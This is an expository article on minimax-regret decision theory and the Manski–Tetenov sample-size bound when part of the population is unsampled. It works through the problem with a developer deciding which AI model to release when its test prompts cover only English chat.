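# Decision regret from the share of deployment traffic that AI evaluations do not sample

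## Sampling frames, unsampled traffic and decision regret

Decision regret is the average loss in outcome from choosing something other than the best available option. Statisticians and economists use it to judge how well evidence supports a choice. The same question arises when a developer runs several AI models on test prompts and releases the one with the best average result, because the prompts often represent only some of the requests that the released model will receive. In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, Manski and Tetenov (2015) derived an upper limit on regret for a closely related case, a choice between medical treatments after a trial that could enrol only part of the patient population.

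### One release decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to replace its current chat model, model A, with a candidate, model B. The developer tests each model on its own random sample of prompts from a log of English-language chat. After release, the chosen model will also receive chat in other languages, requests with uploaded files, and agent tasks, which take many steps and use tools such as a browser. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the outcome range (the best possible outcome of one request minus the worst) is 1.

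The target population is all the requests the deployed system will receive, weighted by how much the decision-maker cares about each. The sampling frame is the part of that population from which the developer could have drawn test cases. Requests inside the frame are sampled traffic, and the rest are unsampled traffic. The unsampled share, κ (kappa), is the fraction of the target population outside the frame. For example, of every 1,000 requests, 700 might be English chat, 150 chat in other languages, 100 requests with files and 50 agent tasks. If the sampling frame is the English chat, the other 300 requests are unsampled and κ is 0.30.

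The weights can change κ a good deal. If the developer counts each agent task as five chats, the 50 agent tasks count as 250 requests, the total rises to 1,200, and κ becomes 500/1,200, or about 0.42, instead of 0.30. The example keeps equal weights.

Sampled traffic includes many requests that the test could have drawn but didn't. If the developer draws 400 English prompts and none concerns tax law, English questions about tax law are still in the frame, and another draw might include some. But no draw from an English log will produce a request in Japanese. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how researchers build collections of prompts, makes the same distinction, noting that an empty cell in a finite sample does not prove that the missing region had no chance of collection. Using prompts from real people does little to solve this problem. Public collections such as WildChat and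 LMSYS-Chat-1M hold genuine conversations, but from the users of particular interfaces, and a support log from another product would describe a different population.

### Sampling error and coverage error

A test score can differ from the true success rate by chance because the developer tested only some of the prompts in the frame. This is called sampling error. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Sampling*, a guide for field researchers, illustrates it with six people whose incomes average about $32,000. One sample of four of them averages about $25,000, but the mean of the averages from all fifteen possible samples of four equals the true average. For a success rate p and n random prompts, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). If model B's true rate on English chat is 0.80, the standard error is 0.02 with 400 prompts and 0.002 with 40,000.

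Coverage error comes from a mismatch between the sampling frame and the target population, and it does not depend on sample size. *Chapter 5 Total Survey Error framework*, a teaching text, describes a firm with an outdated staff list. The people on the list earn 1,515 on average and the actual staff earn 1,475, so surveying everyone on the list would still overestimate average earnings by 40. Household health surveys have the same problem with homeless and nomadic people, and *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a review of surveys on maternal and child health, states that no sample size corrects it.

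The survey formula for this error follows from a weighted average. Write μ₁ for the mean outcome on sampled traffic, μ₀ for the mean on unsampled traffic and μ for the mean over the whole target population. Then

μ = (1 − κ)μ₁ + κμ₀,

and subtracting μ from μ₁ gives

coverage bias = μ₁ − μ = κ(μ₁ − μ₀).

*Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020) applies this formula to survey data. It uses 402,578 respondents to a large American telephone survey on health to calculate what a web survey would have found if it had reached every internet user and nobody else. The uncovered share was 15.0%. Among internet users, 14.8% reported fair or poor health, against 38.2% of the others, a difference of −23.4 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by 0.15 gives a bias of −3.5 points, so the web survey would have reported 14.8% when the true figure was 18.3%. For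 smoking, the same uncovered share gave a bias of only −0.7 points, and for binge drinking it gave +1.4, because internet users binge drink more. So κ alone does not determine the size or direction of the bias. Hsia and colleagues could calculate it only because the telephone survey had also reached people without internet access, whereas a developer with only an English test set has no figure for μ₀.

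In the running example, suppose model B succeeds on 80% of sampled traffic and 50% of unsampled traffic. The coverage bias is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.09, and the true success rate is 0.71. A typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.84 with 400 prompts, and from about 0.796 to 0.804 with 40,000. Neither interval contains 0.71, and the larger sample only makes the estimate look more precise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a safety example, in which a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech yields precise but incomplete estimates.

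Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated a related failure on PRISM, a dataset of AI conversations in which users had graded every response for satisfaction, so the true averages were known. They drew samples that included responses users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

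The sampling problem in PRISM is milder than the one in the English test set, because every response in PRISM had some chance of selection. An analyst who knows those chances can correct the estimate by weighting each response by the inverse of its probability of selection. Japanese requests had no chance of selection for the English test set, so it contains none to weight.

Economists would call the developer's difficulty an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from seeing only a sample, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows. Even a developer who knew that model B's rate on English chat was exactly 0.80 would know only that its overall rate was between 0.56, if B fails every unsampled request, and 0.86, if it fails none.

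### How the winner of the test can lose in deployment

Biased scores can lead to a bad choice only when the gap between the models changes from one body of traffic to another. If both models did 30 points worse on unsampled traffic than on English chat, both test scores would be 9 points too high, and the model with the higher score would still be the better one. The table shows a case where the gap changes, which could happen if the developer had tuned model B mainly on English chat.

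| Traffic | Share | Model A (in service) | Model B (candidate) | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat (sampled) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Other languages, files, agent tasks (unsampled) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Whole target population | 1.00 | 0.742 | 0.710 | −0.032 |

The last column shows B's advantage, the difference in mean outcome between two options on a stated body of traffic. B leads by 4 points on the traffic that the developer can test but trails by 3.2 points over the whole target population, since 0.70 × 0.04 − 0.30 × 0.20 = −0.032. A is the better model to deploy whenever its lead on the unsampled traffic exceeds (0.70 × 0.04)/0.30, or about 9.3 points, well below the 20 points here.

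Regret is the average outcome of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. If the developer releases B, the regret is 0.742 − 0.710 = 0.032, or 32 extra failures in every thousand requests. If the developer keeps A, the regret is zero, even though A fails on about a quarter of requests, because no available option does better.

The developer does not know the true success rates in the table, so it cannot calculate the regret of a particular choice. It can, however, evaluate its decision rule, the procedure that turns test results into a choice. The most natural rule is the empirical success rule, which chooses the option with the best average in the test sample. A rule's regret in a given state of the world (a full set of true success rates, such as those in the table) is its average regret over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With two options, this equals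 the probability of choosing the worse one times the gap between their true success rates. A rule's maximum regret is its largest regret across all the states of the world considered possible.

Suppose the sampling frame covers all deployment traffic and each model is tested on 400 prompts, with true success rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. If the models differ by 1 point, the empirical success rule picks the worse one about 39% of the time, but each mistake lowers the success rate by only 1 point, so the regret is about 0.004. If they differ by 10 points, a mistake lowers it by 10 points but happens in roughly one test in 400, so the regret is about 0.0002. Regret is greatest, at about 0.006, when the gap is about 2.7 points. Testing on more prompts pushes that maximum towards zero.

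In the state of the world shown in the table, more prompts increase regret. With 25 prompts per model, A often leads on English chat by chance, so the rule picks B only about 63% of the time and its regret is about 0.020. With 400 prompts, it picks B about 91% of the time and the regret rises to 0.029. With 10,000, it picks B practically always and the regret reaches the full 0.032. Kawano and colleagues quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng on this effect: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Some states are worse than this one, and covering them all requires a bound of the kind that Manski and Tetenov derived.

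### Wald, Savage and the alternative to significance tests

The regret criterion grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, which recast statistics as a theory of decisions. Wald proposed that statisticians judge a procedure by its average performance over all the samples it might meet, in every state of the world they think possible. For people unwilling to put probabilities on those states, he studied the minimax criterion, which chooses the procedure whose worst loss is smallest. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, suggested measuring the loss in each state relative to the best choice available in that state. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, give this as the origin of minimax regret, which chooses the procedure whose worst loss, measured in Savage's way, is smallest. From 2004 onwards,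 Charles Manski and others applied it to choosing medical treatments from trial data.

Savage's change matters in practice because, if the developer considers every state possible, the worst state is one where both models fail on every request. A criterion based only on the worst outcome gives every decision rule the same score, so it rates a careful test no higher than a coin toss. Savage called that criterion "ultrapessimistic". Regret in the same state is zero, since no choice would have helped, so regret compares rules by the states where the choice makes a difference. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that in common settings with equal sample sizes, the empirical success rule comes close to minimizing maximum regret, which is a good reason to take the ordinary practice of picking the top scorer seriously.

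Adding a third model can reverse the criterion's ranking of the first two. Some decision theorists regard this as irrational, but Manski does not accept that it disqualifies the criterion. Bayesian statisticians would rather assign a probability to each state and average over the states. Manski and Tetenov find that approach compelling for decision-makers who have credible probabilities, and use maximum regret for those who have none.

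Medical researchers have mostly used neither method. They keep the old treatment unless the new one beats it by a statistically significant margin. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that this convention allows a 5% chance of wrongly switching and a 10–20% chance of wrongly keeping the old treatment, with no reason for the difference, and that it ignores how serious each mistake would be. The convention also doesn't extend naturally to three or more options.

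Suppose English chat were the whole deployment, so that model B really was better by 4 points. With 400 prompts per model, a one-sided test at the 5% level would keep model A about 61% of the time, for a regret of about 0.024. The empirical success rule would keep A about 9% of the time, for a regret of about 0.003. A developer with a reason to favour A because it is already in service, such as the cost of switching, can subtract that cost from B's outcomes and then apply the empirical success rule.

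Manski and Tetenov calculated how large a trial must be to keep maximum regret to 0.01 when there are two treatments and each patient's outcome is a success or a failure. The trial needs 145 patients per treatment under the empirical success rule and 3,488 under the 5% significance test. Both figures assume that the trial draws its patients from the whole target population.

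## The regret bound, derived step by step

Manski and Tetenov wrote for medical researchers deciding how many patients to enrol in a trial. In their set-up, a health planner must choose among treatments for a population and wants the highest average outcome. In the simplest version, the planner cannot tell patients apart, and one patient's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. The planner knows the outcome range, M, and assumes nothing else. Every possible pattern of outcomes counts as a state of the world, including those in which a promising new drug harms everyone who takes it.

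No finite trial makes it possible to pick the best treatment in every state, so Manski and Tetenov use a weaker target, ε-optimality. A rule is ε-optimal if, in every state, its average outcome over all the samples the trial might draw is within ε of the best treatment's average outcome. Equivalently, its maximum regret is at most ε. If the developer in the running example sets ε at 0.05, it accepts an average loss of up to 50 successes per 1,000 requests. Because the guarantee concerns an average over possible samples, one unlucky test can still lead to a larger loss.

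Manski and Tetenov suggest setting ε equal to the smallest difference between treatments that clinicians consider meaningful. If two treatments differ by no more than ε, choosing the worse one produces regret of at most ε, so only larger differences can violate the guarantee. For example, a published trial of blood pressure drugs used a threshold of 15 percentage points in the share of patients reaching a target pressure, and a trial of an ointment used 5 points in the infection rate. In his lecture slides *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, Tetenov (2017) reports a suspicion that researchers often pick the threshold to justify a sample size that other constraints had already fixed.

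### The bound for a fully representative sample

Suppose first that the trial can draw on the whole target population, so κ is 0. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) derived the bound for two options, and the 2015 working paper extended it to any number of options.

Let the better of two options have a mean outcome higher by Δ (delta), and let the test use n cases per option. The empirical success rule can pick the worse option only if that option does at least as well in the test, which means that sampling error must wipe out the whole gap. The mistake then costs Δ. So

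regret ≤ Δ × P(the worse option does at least as well in the test).

An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 puts a ceiling on this probability. It applies to averages of independent outcomes that cannot fall outside a fixed range, and it requires no other knowledge of how the outcomes are distributed. For two samples of n cases each, it gives

P(the worse option does at least as well) ≤ exp(−nΔ²/M²),

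where exp is the exponential function. Large gaps and large samples both make a mistake less likely. Combining the two lines gives

regret ≤ Δ × exp(−nΔ²/M²).

The planner does not know Δ, so the bound has to hold for the value that makes the right-hand side largest. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives 1 − 2nΔ²/M² = 0, so the worst gap is Δ = M/√(2n). At that gap the exponential equals exp(−1/2), and therefore

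maximum regret ≤ M/√(2en) ≈ 0.4289 × M/√n,

where e is about 2.718. With M = 1 and 400 prompts per model, the worst gap is about 3.5 points and the bound is 0.0214. Halving the bound takes four times as many prompts.

To find a sufficient sample size, set the bound equal to ε and solve for n:

n ≥ (1/(2e)) × (M/ε)² ≈ 0.184 × (M/ε)².

For ε = 0.05 and M = 1, this gives 73.6, so 74 cases per option are enough.

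Manski and Tetenov also proved that, for a given total number of cases, an equal split gives the lowest bound. If the developer split 800 prompts into 100 for model A and 700 for model B, the bound would be about 0.032 instead of 0.0214, because the smaller sample for A raises the bound more than the larger sample for B lowers it.

With K options, any of the K − 1 inferior ones might score highest by chance. The simplest extension adds their contributions, multiplying the two-option bound by K − 1. That sum grows too fast when there are many options, because they cannot all score highest at once. Manski and Tetenov therefore gave another proof, based on the largest sampling error among the comparisons with the best option. It yields a bound of M × √(ln K / n), where ln is the natural logarithm. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) restates both formulas and notes that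 the sum is tighter for two or three options and the logarithmic formula for four or more. For seven options, the sum gives a bound of 2.57 M/√n and the logarithmic formula gives 1.40 M/√n.

The blood pressure study compared seven drugs and enrolled between 178 and 188 patients per drug. With ε set at the study's 15-point threshold, a slightly sharper version of the logarithmic bound requires 81 patients per drug.

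### How loose the bound is

When there are two options and each outcome is a success or a failure, a computer can find the maximum regret of the empirical success rule exactly by checking every pair of success rates. The smallest case, with one patient per treatment, can be worked out by hand. If the planner tosses a coin when both treatments succeed or both fail, the planner picks the worse treatment with probability (1 − Δ)/2, so the regret is Δ(1 − Δ)/2. The maximum is 0.125, at Δ = 0.5. One patient per treatment is therefore enough for ε = 0.15, whereas the bound for n = 1 is 0.429.

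Manski and Tetenov's calculations for larger samples give the following numbers of cases per option. Both significance tests are one-sided.

| ε | Empirical success rule, exact | Empirical success rule, from the bound | 5% significance test, exact | 1% significance test, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 1,840 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 205 | 382 | 879 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 74 | 138 | 310 |
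| 0.10 | 2 | 19 | 33 | 79 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 35 |

The bound requires roughly ten times as many cases as the exact calculation. Most of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every distribution of outcomes within the range and overstates the chance of a mistake. With 400 prompts per model and the 3.5-point gap, the inequality gives an upper limit of 61% on the chance that the worse model wins. The actual chance is about 16% for success rates near one half. Manski and Tetenov mention a newer inequality that would lower the regret bound by up to 23.5% in large samples, which would still leave it well above the exact answer.

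They advise computing the exact requirement wherever feasible. The bound is still useful for comparing several options or for outcomes scored on a scale, where exact calculation is much harder.

### Sample sizes set by hypothesis tests

The empirical success rule needs far fewer cases than either significance test at every ε in the table. According to Tetenov, the 5% test has about five times the maximum regret of the empirical success rule for the same sample. Because regret shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test needs about 25 times as many cases to reach the same ε. The 1% test does even worse because it requires stronger evidence to replace the old treatment, and so misses more improvements.

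Medical researchers usually choose a sample size with a power calculation. They choose a difference worth detecting and enrol enough patients for the test to detect it with a probability of 80% or 90%. For a 10-point difference, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the calculation gives 309 patients per treatment. If the true difference is 10 points, the test misses it 20% of the time, so the regret is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The procedure's maximum regret is higher, at 0.0338, because the test misses smaller differences far more often. With the same 309 patients per treatment, the empirical success rule would have a maximum regret of about 0.007.

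The MSLT-II cancer trial shows how much this could change an actual design. It compared surgery to remove nearby lymph nodes with regular ultrasound checks in melanoma patients whose disease had reached a lymph node. Its investigators wanted an 83% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, and assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to observation. *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) inferred from this that they would tolerate a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085, the chance of missing the difference times its size. It calculated that 244 patients per option would keep maximum regret to that level under the empirical success rule. The calculation also counted the chronic swelling that surgery can cause as a loss of one fifth of a patient's welfare.

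The smaller figure is a fair guide only if clinicians will follow the empirical success rule. The article's argument covers only choices between treatments already in use, because drug approval trials also involve legal constraints and the incentives of the companies that run them.

It also matters that regret is measured as an average. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) examines a planner who averages squared regret instead, and so treats one large loss as worse than several small ones with the same total. To give the same worst-case guarantee on that measure, the empirical success rule needs nearly 40% more cases than the best rule. That is a meaningful increase, but it is small compared with the 25-fold difference between the empirical success rule and the 5% test on ordinary regret.

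### Adding an unsampled share

All these sample sizes assume that the trial represents the whole target population. Few trials do, because they enrol only people who meet the entry criteria and agree to take part. At the end of the working paper, Manski and Tetenov extend the bound to such trials. They assume that the planner knows κ and that it is the same in every state of the world, but they place no restriction on how outcomes outside the sampling frame relate to outcomes inside it. A treatment that cures everyone in the frame might therefore cure nobody outside it, and the trial data provide no evidence either way.

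As before, μ₁ and μ₀ are mean outcomes on the sampled and unsampled parts of the population, now written μ₁(t) and μ₀(t) for an option t. With max standing for the highest value among all the options, the regret from choosing t is

regret of t = max[(1 − κ)μ₁ + κμ₀] − [(1 − κ)μ₁(t) + κμ₀(t)].

The maximum of a sum is never larger than the sum of the separate maxima. Whichever option is best overall, it cannot beat the best option for the sampled part on that part, and it cannot beat the best option for the unsampled part there either. Splitting the maximum in this way gives

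regret of t ≤ (1 − κ)[max μ₁ − μ₁(t)] + κ[max μ₀ − μ₀(t)].

In the running example, model A is the better single choice, at 0.742. The sum of the separate maxima is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.77, which is what the developer would get by using model B for English chat and model A for everything else. Comparing B with this mixture limits the regret from releasing B to at most 0.06, while the actual regret is 0.032. The inequality never understates the loss but can overstate it, because it compares the choice with a combination that may not be available.

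The next step is to average both sides over all the samples the test might draw. For the sampled part, the average of max μ₁ − μ₁(t) is the regret of the empirical success rule in a population made up entirely of sampled cases. By the earlier result, this regret is at most 0.4289 × M/√n for two options.

On the unsampled part there is nothing to average usefully, since the data contain no information about μ₀. Manski and Tetenov replace max μ₀ − μ₀(t) with the largest value it could possibly take. Two means of outcomes that all lie within a range of M cannot differ by more than M. The full bound is therefore

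maximum regret ≤ (1 − κ) × 0.4289 × M/√n + κM.

The part that contains n is the sampling term, and κM is the coverage term. More testing shrinks the sampling term towards zero but does not change the coverage term. With κ = 0.30 and 400 prompts per model, the bound is 0.015 + 0.30 = 0.315. With 40,000 prompts per model, it is still above 0.301. For more than two options, the corresponding formula for a representative sample replaces 0.4289 × M/√n, and the coverage term stays the same.

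Almost all of the 0.315 comes from the worst-case replacement. Model A's actual lead on the unsampled traffic is 0.20, which would contribute 0.06, but the bound has to allow for a lead of 1, which contributes 0.30. The derivation proves that regret cannot exceed 0.315, but it does not establish whether regret can reach that value.

The journal version of the working paper, Manski and Tetenov's *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice* (2016), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, appears to omit the result with an unsampled share. Its abstract does not mention partial coverage, but neither does the working paper's, so this is weak evidence. Tetenov's 2017 slides are stronger evidence, because they present the article's bounds for representative samples, and how to divide a trial among groups of patients, without any term for an unsampled share. The later article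 on the melanoma trial likewise describes the 2016 results as applying to trials with "perfect internal and external validity", meaning sound experiments on a representative sample. None of this is conclusive, so the 2015 working paper is the right source to cite for the coverage term. The proof is short enough to check line by line.

### How the unsampled share uses up the tolerance

To guarantee ε-optimality with this bound, the two terms together must not exceed ε. With M = 1, that condition is

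(1 − κ) × 0.4289/√n + κ ≤ ε.

Subtracting κ from both sides and dividing by 1 − κ gives

0.4289/√n ≤ (ε − κ)/(1 − κ).

This is the condition for a fully representative sample, with (ε − κ)/(1 − κ) in place of ε. The coverage term uses κ of the tolerance, leaving ε − κ for sampling error. Dividing by 1 − κ raises this allowance slightly, because sampling error affects only the sampled share of the population. For any other outcome range, κM replaces κ in the numerator.

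The required number of cases per option becomes

n ≥ 0.184 × ((1 − κ)/(ε − κ))².

For ε = 0.05, the requirement grows slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Unsampled share κ | Tolerance left for sampling error, (ε − κ)/(1 − κ) | Cases per option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 0.0404 | 113 |
| 0.02 | 0.0306 | 197 |
| 0.03 | 0.0206 | 433 |
| 0.04 | 0.0104 | 1,696 |
| 0.045 | 0.0052 | 6,711 |
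| 0.049 | 0.0011 | 166,356 |
| 0.05 | 0 | no finite number |

Halving the remaining tolerance quadruples the required sample. Near the limit, slightly widening the sampling frame can therefore save far more work than any improvement in testing. A developer that cut its unsampled share from 4.9% to 4% of the target population would need about one hundredth as many test cases for the same guarantee.

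Manski and Tetenov state the requirement as κM ≤ ε. The inequality has to be strict, because equality leaves none of the tolerance ε for sampling error, which every finite test has. If the coverage term κM is larger than ε, the bound would not guarantee ε-optimality even if the planner knew every option's exact mean on the sampled part.

For two options with success-or-failure outcomes, the exact calculations greatly reduce the number of cases needed in the middle of the table. At κ = 0.02, the remaining tolerance is slightly above 0.03, and the number needed per option falls from 197 to 17. At κ = 0.04, the remaining tolerance is slightly above 0.01, and the number falls from 1,696 to 145. At κ = 0.05, the exact calculations do not help, because they tighten only the sampling term. In the running example, where κ is 0.30, the bound cannot guarantee any tolerance of 0.30 or less, however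 many English prompts the developer tests.

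## How much of the regret no amount of testing removes

The bound in the previous section can be well above the worst loss that could actually happen. For two models and an outcome range of 1, short derivations show that no decision rule can have a maximum regret below half the coverage term κ, however large the test is, and that a developer that tests very thoroughly and then releases the winner has a maximum regret of κ. So half of the coverage term is unavoidable, and the other half comes from giving all the traffic to one model.

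### A floor for every decision rule

Two states of the world are enough for the proof. In both, models A and B have the same success rate on sampled traffic. On unsampled traffic, A succeeds on every request and B fails on every request in the first state, and the reverse is true in the second.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's advantage on sampled traffic | 0 | 0 |
| B's advantage on unsampled traffic | +1 | −1 |
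| B's advantage over the whole target population | +κ | −κ |
| Regret from releasing A | κ | 0 |
| Regret from releasing B | 0 | κ |

The test draws only on sampled traffic, so its results follow the same distribution in both states. Any decision rule therefore has the same chance, q, of releasing B in State 1 as in State 2. Its regret is κ(1 − q) in State 1 and κq in State 2. These add up to κ, so at least one is κ/2 or more. This holds for any number of prompts and for randomized rules. In the running example, κ is 0.30, so the larger regret is at least 0.15, or 150 successes per 1,000 requests.

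The floor on maximum regret rises with the number of candidates. Suppose K models tie on sampled traffic, and consider K possible states. In each state, a different model succeeds on every unsampled request while the others fail. A rule's probabilities of releasing each model add up to 1, so its regret averages κ(1 − 1/K) over these states, and its maximum regret is at least that. For seven models the floor is about 0.86κ, which is not far below the coverage term in the upper bound.

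Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, proved a stronger result for two options eight years before Manski and Tetenov's working paper. Stoye studied the same coverage problem, in which a trial samples from a known share of the target population and the rest may respond to treatment in any way, and calculated the lowest maximum regret that any rule can achieve with a given number of observations. This minimum falls as the sample grows, reaches κ/2 at a finite sample size, and then stops falling.

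Stoye's formula gives the following numbers for success-or-failure outcomes. The counts of test results include both models, and a fair coin decides which model receives each prompt.

| Unsampled share κ | Floor κ/2 | Test results needed to reach the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | about 15,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 567 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 127 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

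The number of results is only nine because the worst case involves a tie on sampled traffic, where no test of any size helps the developer. Larger tests help in states where one model has a clear lead on sampled traffic, but those states don't determine the maximum regret.

A larger test can raise the maximum regret of a rule that always picks a winner. In Stoye's design, a natural rule counts each success as a vote for the model that produced it and each failure as a vote for the other model, then releases the model with more votes. At κ = 0.30, this rule's maximum regret is about 0.15 with nine results and about 0.25 with 800, and it approaches 0.30 as the test grows. This happens for the same reason as in the running example, where more prompts made the developer more likely to release the wrong model.

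All this assumes that the developer knows κ. Stoye showed that if the developer knows only a range for κ, the minimax-regret choice is to act as if κ had its largest possible value. Under this criterion, a developer that cannot rule out κ = 1 should ignore the test and choose each model with equal probability. Even a rough estimate of the unsampled share is therefore useful if it comes with a credible upper limit.

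### What exact knowledge of sampled traffic can settle

Now suppose that the developer has tested so much that sampling error has vanished, and write a for B's advantage on sampled traffic. B's advantage on unsampled traffic could lie anywhere from −1 to +1. Its advantage over the whole target population therefore lies between

(1 − κ)a − κ and (1 − κ)a + κ.

Manski (2025) points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that an experiment on a known fraction of a population narrows the possibilities for the whole population, even if we assume nothing about the rest. Here the remaining uncertainty is an interval of width 2κ.

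To certify that B is the better model is to establish it in every state of the world that the assumptions allow. That requires the lower end of the interval to be above zero, which gives

a > κ/(1 − κ).

To be certified, B needs a lead on sampled traffic of more than 5.3 percentage points at κ = 0.05, 11 points at κ = 0.10, and 43 points at κ = 0.30. At κ = 0.50 the threshold reaches 100 points, the largest possible lead, and at higher values of κ no result on sampled traffic can certify either model.

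In the running example, B leads by 4 points on English chat. With κ = 0.30, its overall advantage could be anything from −0.272 to +0.328, so even knowing both success rates on English chat exactly would not show which model is better overall. A 4-point lead would be enough only if κ were below 0.04/1.04, or about 3.8%. Model comparisons often depend on leads of a few points, and leads that small can show which model is better only when the sampling frame leaves out very little traffic.

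### Splitting traffic between the models

Below the threshold, either choice could be wrong. If B's lead on sampled traffic is close to zero, the regret from releasing B can be nearly κ, and so can the regret from keeping A. The developer could also send a randomly selected share z of all requests to B and the rest to A.

If B is in fact the worse model overall, it trails by at most κ − (1 − κ)a, and the split costs z times that. If B is better, it leads by at most κ + (1 − κ)a, and the split costs (1 − z) times that. Raising z makes the first loss larger and the second smaller, so the maximum is lowest where the two are equal:

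z = 1/2 + (1 − κ)a/(2κ).

The maximum regret is then

κ/2 − ((1 − κ)a)²/(2κ),

which is never more than κ/2. As B's lead grows towards the threshold κ/(1 − κ), its share of traffic rises to 100% and the maximum regret falls to zero. This is where a large test pays off.

The table applies these formulas to the running example. The last column uses the true success rates from the first section, which make A 3.2 points better overall.

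| Choice | Maximum regret, given a 4-point lead for B on English chat | Regret in the example's actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A for all traffic | 0.328 | 0 |
| Release B for all traffic | 0.272 | 0.032 |
| Send 55% to B and 45% to A | 0.149 | 0.017 |

The split nearly halves the worst loss. In the actual state, it does better than releasing B and worse than keeping A, because the average outcome of any random split lies between those of the two models.

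Manski published this allocation rule in 2007, in an article on trials with missing outcomes, and Stoye built on it. Someone whose outcome is missing from a trial poses the same problem as someone the trial could not enrol, provided nothing is known about how either would have responded. Manski (2005) had already shown, in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, that the case for splitting also applies beyond missing data. If each of two options is better than the other in some possible state, and maximum regret varies continuously with the split, the allocation that minimizes maximum regret gives some of the population to each option. The proof is the balancing argument above, without the specific formulas.

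Tossing a coin once and giving all the traffic to the model it picks has the same maximum regret as an even split, because regret is averaged over the outcomes of the toss. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, a 2025 paper by Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate why randomising helps. A player who must commit to one side can lose every time, while a player who picks a side at random breaks even on average. The developer should still care whether it tosses a coin or splits the traffic. If the models tie on sampled traffic and one is far worse on the rest, the coin toss leads to a loss of κ half the time and no loss the other half, while an even split leads to a certain loss of κ/2.

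When κ is above 0.5, a developer that applies the empirical success rule to unlimited data has a higher maximum regret than one that runs no test and splits traffic evenly between the two models. The rule releases B whenever B has any lead on sampled traffic. If A is better by the full outcome range on unsampled traffic, regret approaches κ as B's lead shrinks to zero. Splitting traffic evenly gives a regret of half the gap between the models, and that gap cannot exceed 1, so the maximum regret is 0.5.

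The data are still useful, but the empirical success rule uses them poorly. At κ = 0.60, its maximum regret is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for an even split made without data and 0.30 for a developer that knows the sampled means and splits by the formula above. These figures apply only to the worst states. If B were 40 points better on every kind of traffic, the empirical success rule would have no regret, and the even split would lose 20 points.

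Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, found that with three or more options, the minimax-regret rule may assign everyone to the same option, even when no option is ruled out as inferior. Manski gives a simple case in which a third treatment always has the same average outcome as the best split between the other two. Giving everyone the third treatment is then as good as splitting. A developer with a cautious middle candidate might likewise not need to run several models at once.

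### When to split after a test of limited size

A real test has some sampling error in addition to the coverage problem. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, studied experiments whose participants may be a selective subset of the people to be treated, so that even a large sample can mislead. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, extended this work and found exactly when splitting is necessary in one important case.

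In one example, a government is considering a policy that other countries have tried. Its estimate of the policy's effect in the most similar country is normally distributed with a known standard error. The effect at home may differ from the effect in that country by up to a known gap, k. If k is less than √(π/2) (about 1.25) standard errors, the minimax-regret rule is unique and always makes an all-or-nothing choice, adopting the policy when a weighted combination of the foreign estimates is positive. If k is larger, an all-or-nothing rule that compares such a combination with a fixed cut-off is no longer optimal.

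The switch occurs because the worst state changes as k grows. When k is small, sampling error is the main danger, and following the estimate is the best protection. When k is large, the main danger is an accurate estimate that favors the wrong decision, so the rule has to hedge.

In the release decision, B's measured lead on sampled traffic, multiplied by 1 − κ, estimates that traffic's contribution to B's overall advantage. Unsampled traffic can add or subtract at most κ, so k equals κ. With 400 prompts per model and success rates near one half, the measured lead has a standard error of about 0.035, or 0.025 after multiplying by 0.70. At κ = 0.30, k is about 12 of these smaller standard errors, far above the threshold of 1.25 for splitting. For the same test, splitting becomes optimal once κ exceeds roughly 4.2%. Below that share, the empirical success rule is a sound choice, and more testing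 still reduces the smallest achievable maximum regret.

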